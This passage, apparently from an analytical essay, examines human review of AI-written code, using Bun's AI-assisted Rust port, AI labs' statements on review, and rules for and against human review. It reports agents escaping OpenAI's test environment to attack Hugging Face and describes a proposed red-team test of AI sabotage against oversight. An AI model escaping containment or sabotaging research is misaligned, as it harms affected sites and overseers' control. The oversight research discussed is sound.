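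Liu (2026), a programmer critical of the merge, argues that a canary release can't replace human review. He also objects that Sumner was mostly risking his own work when Bun was a personal project, but by 2026 companies ran their products on it. Liu is right that the two checks find different problems, since early users rarely notice a vulnerability. But the comparison with human review only holds if someone would have read a million lines closely, which would have taken one person more than a year.

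### How AI laboratories describe their own review

Sumner's account is unusually detailed. Most of what the public knows about review inside AI laboratories comes from brief statements, several of which Bodkin and colleagues have collected.

Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In the same report, one employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI, and he places Anthropic on step 3, moving towards step 4. At step 3, automatic reviews and limits on agents' inputs guard against mistakes, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

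OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as "roon" wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. He wrote that they now have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to read what the first one produced.

These are remarks by individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support their case for comprehension audits. People who have stopped reading code are also more likely to post about it than people who still read it. However, Selsam and roon had little to gain by admitting this, and their remarks are consistent with Cherny's description of Anthropic.

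The official measures are weak evidence of how well the review works. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completes most of a task and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the code. OpenAI reports how often people intervene in agents' tasks, but someone who sends a task back because the program crashed may not have read any of the code. Neither company has said what value of these measures would make it slow down.

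Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues that would produce better evidence. In a retrospective, a company would check how much human and automated review each defect had received before it was found. In a red-team exercise, it would direct an AI system to sabotage the company's research and test whether its usual oversight caught the sabotage. Like the experiments with planted defects, the exercise could measure a detection rate, but only for the kinds of sabotage that somebody had thought of.

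### Rules against human review and rules that require it

StrongDM, which sells tools for controlling access to servers and databases, tells its agents in a rule quoted by Newman and colleagues that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian and OWASP require human review.

| | StrongDM | Debian and OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | People must not review code | A person must review every PR |
| Reason | Human deliberation holds back the gains from AI | Security, and the need for a person to be responsible |
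| What the rule depends on | Tests and agents that find what a reader would have found | Reviewers with enough time to read |
| Most likely way to fail | Bugs that no automatic check looks for | Approvals by people who haven't read the change |

The reason in the StrongDM column is the one Newman and colleagues give for that side of the debate in general. They say that much of the argument on both sides comes from vendors, standards bodies, researchers and social media anecdotes, and that online critics have attacked the quality of the code these agent-run "factories" have made public. Arguments about bottlenecks or responsibility do not show how many defects escape under either rule. Finding that out would require comparing escaped defects in similar projects that follow different rules.

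Sumner's port wouldn't have fitted either rule well. StrongDM's rule would have barred him from reading the two versions side by side, which was how he checked that his reviewing agents were working. A rule requiring human review would have taken one person more than a year of reading, unless he counted his partial reading as a review.

A ban on human review is harder to defend than making it optional. The best review agent in Yang and colleagues' test still missed more than a quarter of the known bugs, so people could find some of the rest. A ban makes sense only if they would catch more bugs by spending the same hours on something else, such as writing tests or deciding exactly what the program should do. That may well be true for a team that would otherwise skim everything, but it is much less plausible for a ten-line change to a login check.

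A review requirement is easier to justify for Debian than for a company. Debian's volunteer maintainers often receive work from people they can't supervise, so a reviewer may be the only person who answers to the project's users. A company can control how its agents work and can fix a bad release itself. But reviewers can be responsible for a change and still miss its bugs, and overloaded reviewers who have to approve everything will probably approve more changes without comment.

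### When an approved change does harm

An outage is evidence about human review of AI-written code only if AI wrote the change, a person approved it and the change caused the outage. Even then, review is only one of the safeguards that failed. A test could have exposed the fault, narrower permissions could have limited the damage, and a staged release could have confined the outage to a few users.

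The leak of Claude Code's source code earlier in 2026 was at least partly a failure of release practice. Techzine's *Bun switches from Zig to Rust with Claude's help*, citing The Register, says that a flaw in Bun's bundler, which combines a program's files for release, played a role. Techzine mentions the flaw among the troubles that led to Bun's port to Rust and doesn't link it to AI-written code. A reviewer might have spotted the flaw, and a test might have checked which files the bundler produced. But inspecting the finished package before publication would have revealed the source code whatever the cause.

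Other incidents involve no approved change. Bodkin and colleagues mention recent high-profile incidents with unreleased models at AI laboratories. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had failed to keep the agents inside their test environment, and closer reading of pull requests would probably not have stopped them.

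To judge whether AI makes outages more likely, a company also needs to know what share of its code changes AI writes. If AI wrote 90% of the changes and they were as safe as the rest, about nine in ten outages caused by a code change would still involve AI. A string of such outages would not show whether AI-written changes were riskier. Few of the organisations in the LeadDev survey tracked escaped defects, so most companies would probably struggle to compare the safety of AI-written and other changes, even internally.

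### Which stories get told

heise's *Claude Rewrites Bun Codebase in Rust* reports that on 5 May, two days into the port, Sumner said in a worried online discussion that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". He merged it nine days later. If he had thrown it out, he would have had little reason to write a long article about it in July.

Suppose 100 teams try something similar and 20 succeed. If half of the successful teams write about it but only 5 of the other 80 do, readers will see 10 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 67% when the true rate is 20%. Failures that harm users have the opposite bias, because the news covers major outages but not changes that work.

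The people who comment are also not a random sample of Bun's users. Sumner cites Prisma, whose memory leak was the kind of problem that Rust was supposed to fix. Kelley (2026) replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, criticizing Bun's engineering. Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun had just abandoned. Both may be right, but a random sample of users would be a better guide.

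The Bun port shows that agents can port half a million lines in under two weeks and leave the program working for most of its users, which was reasonable to doubt before May 2026. It doesn't show how often this would work elsewhere. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists what another team would need: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will go. A port can also be checked against the old program, which defines exactly what the new one should do. An engineer who directed agents to write a million lines of new features would have much less to check them against.

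The Bun team could still learn more from this single case by having a Rust expert compare 30 of the 1,448 translated files, chosen at random, with the originals. This would take about 80 hours at 400 lines an hour. If a tenth of the files contained a serious translation mistake, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such file. An expert who noticed only half of the mistakes would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one.
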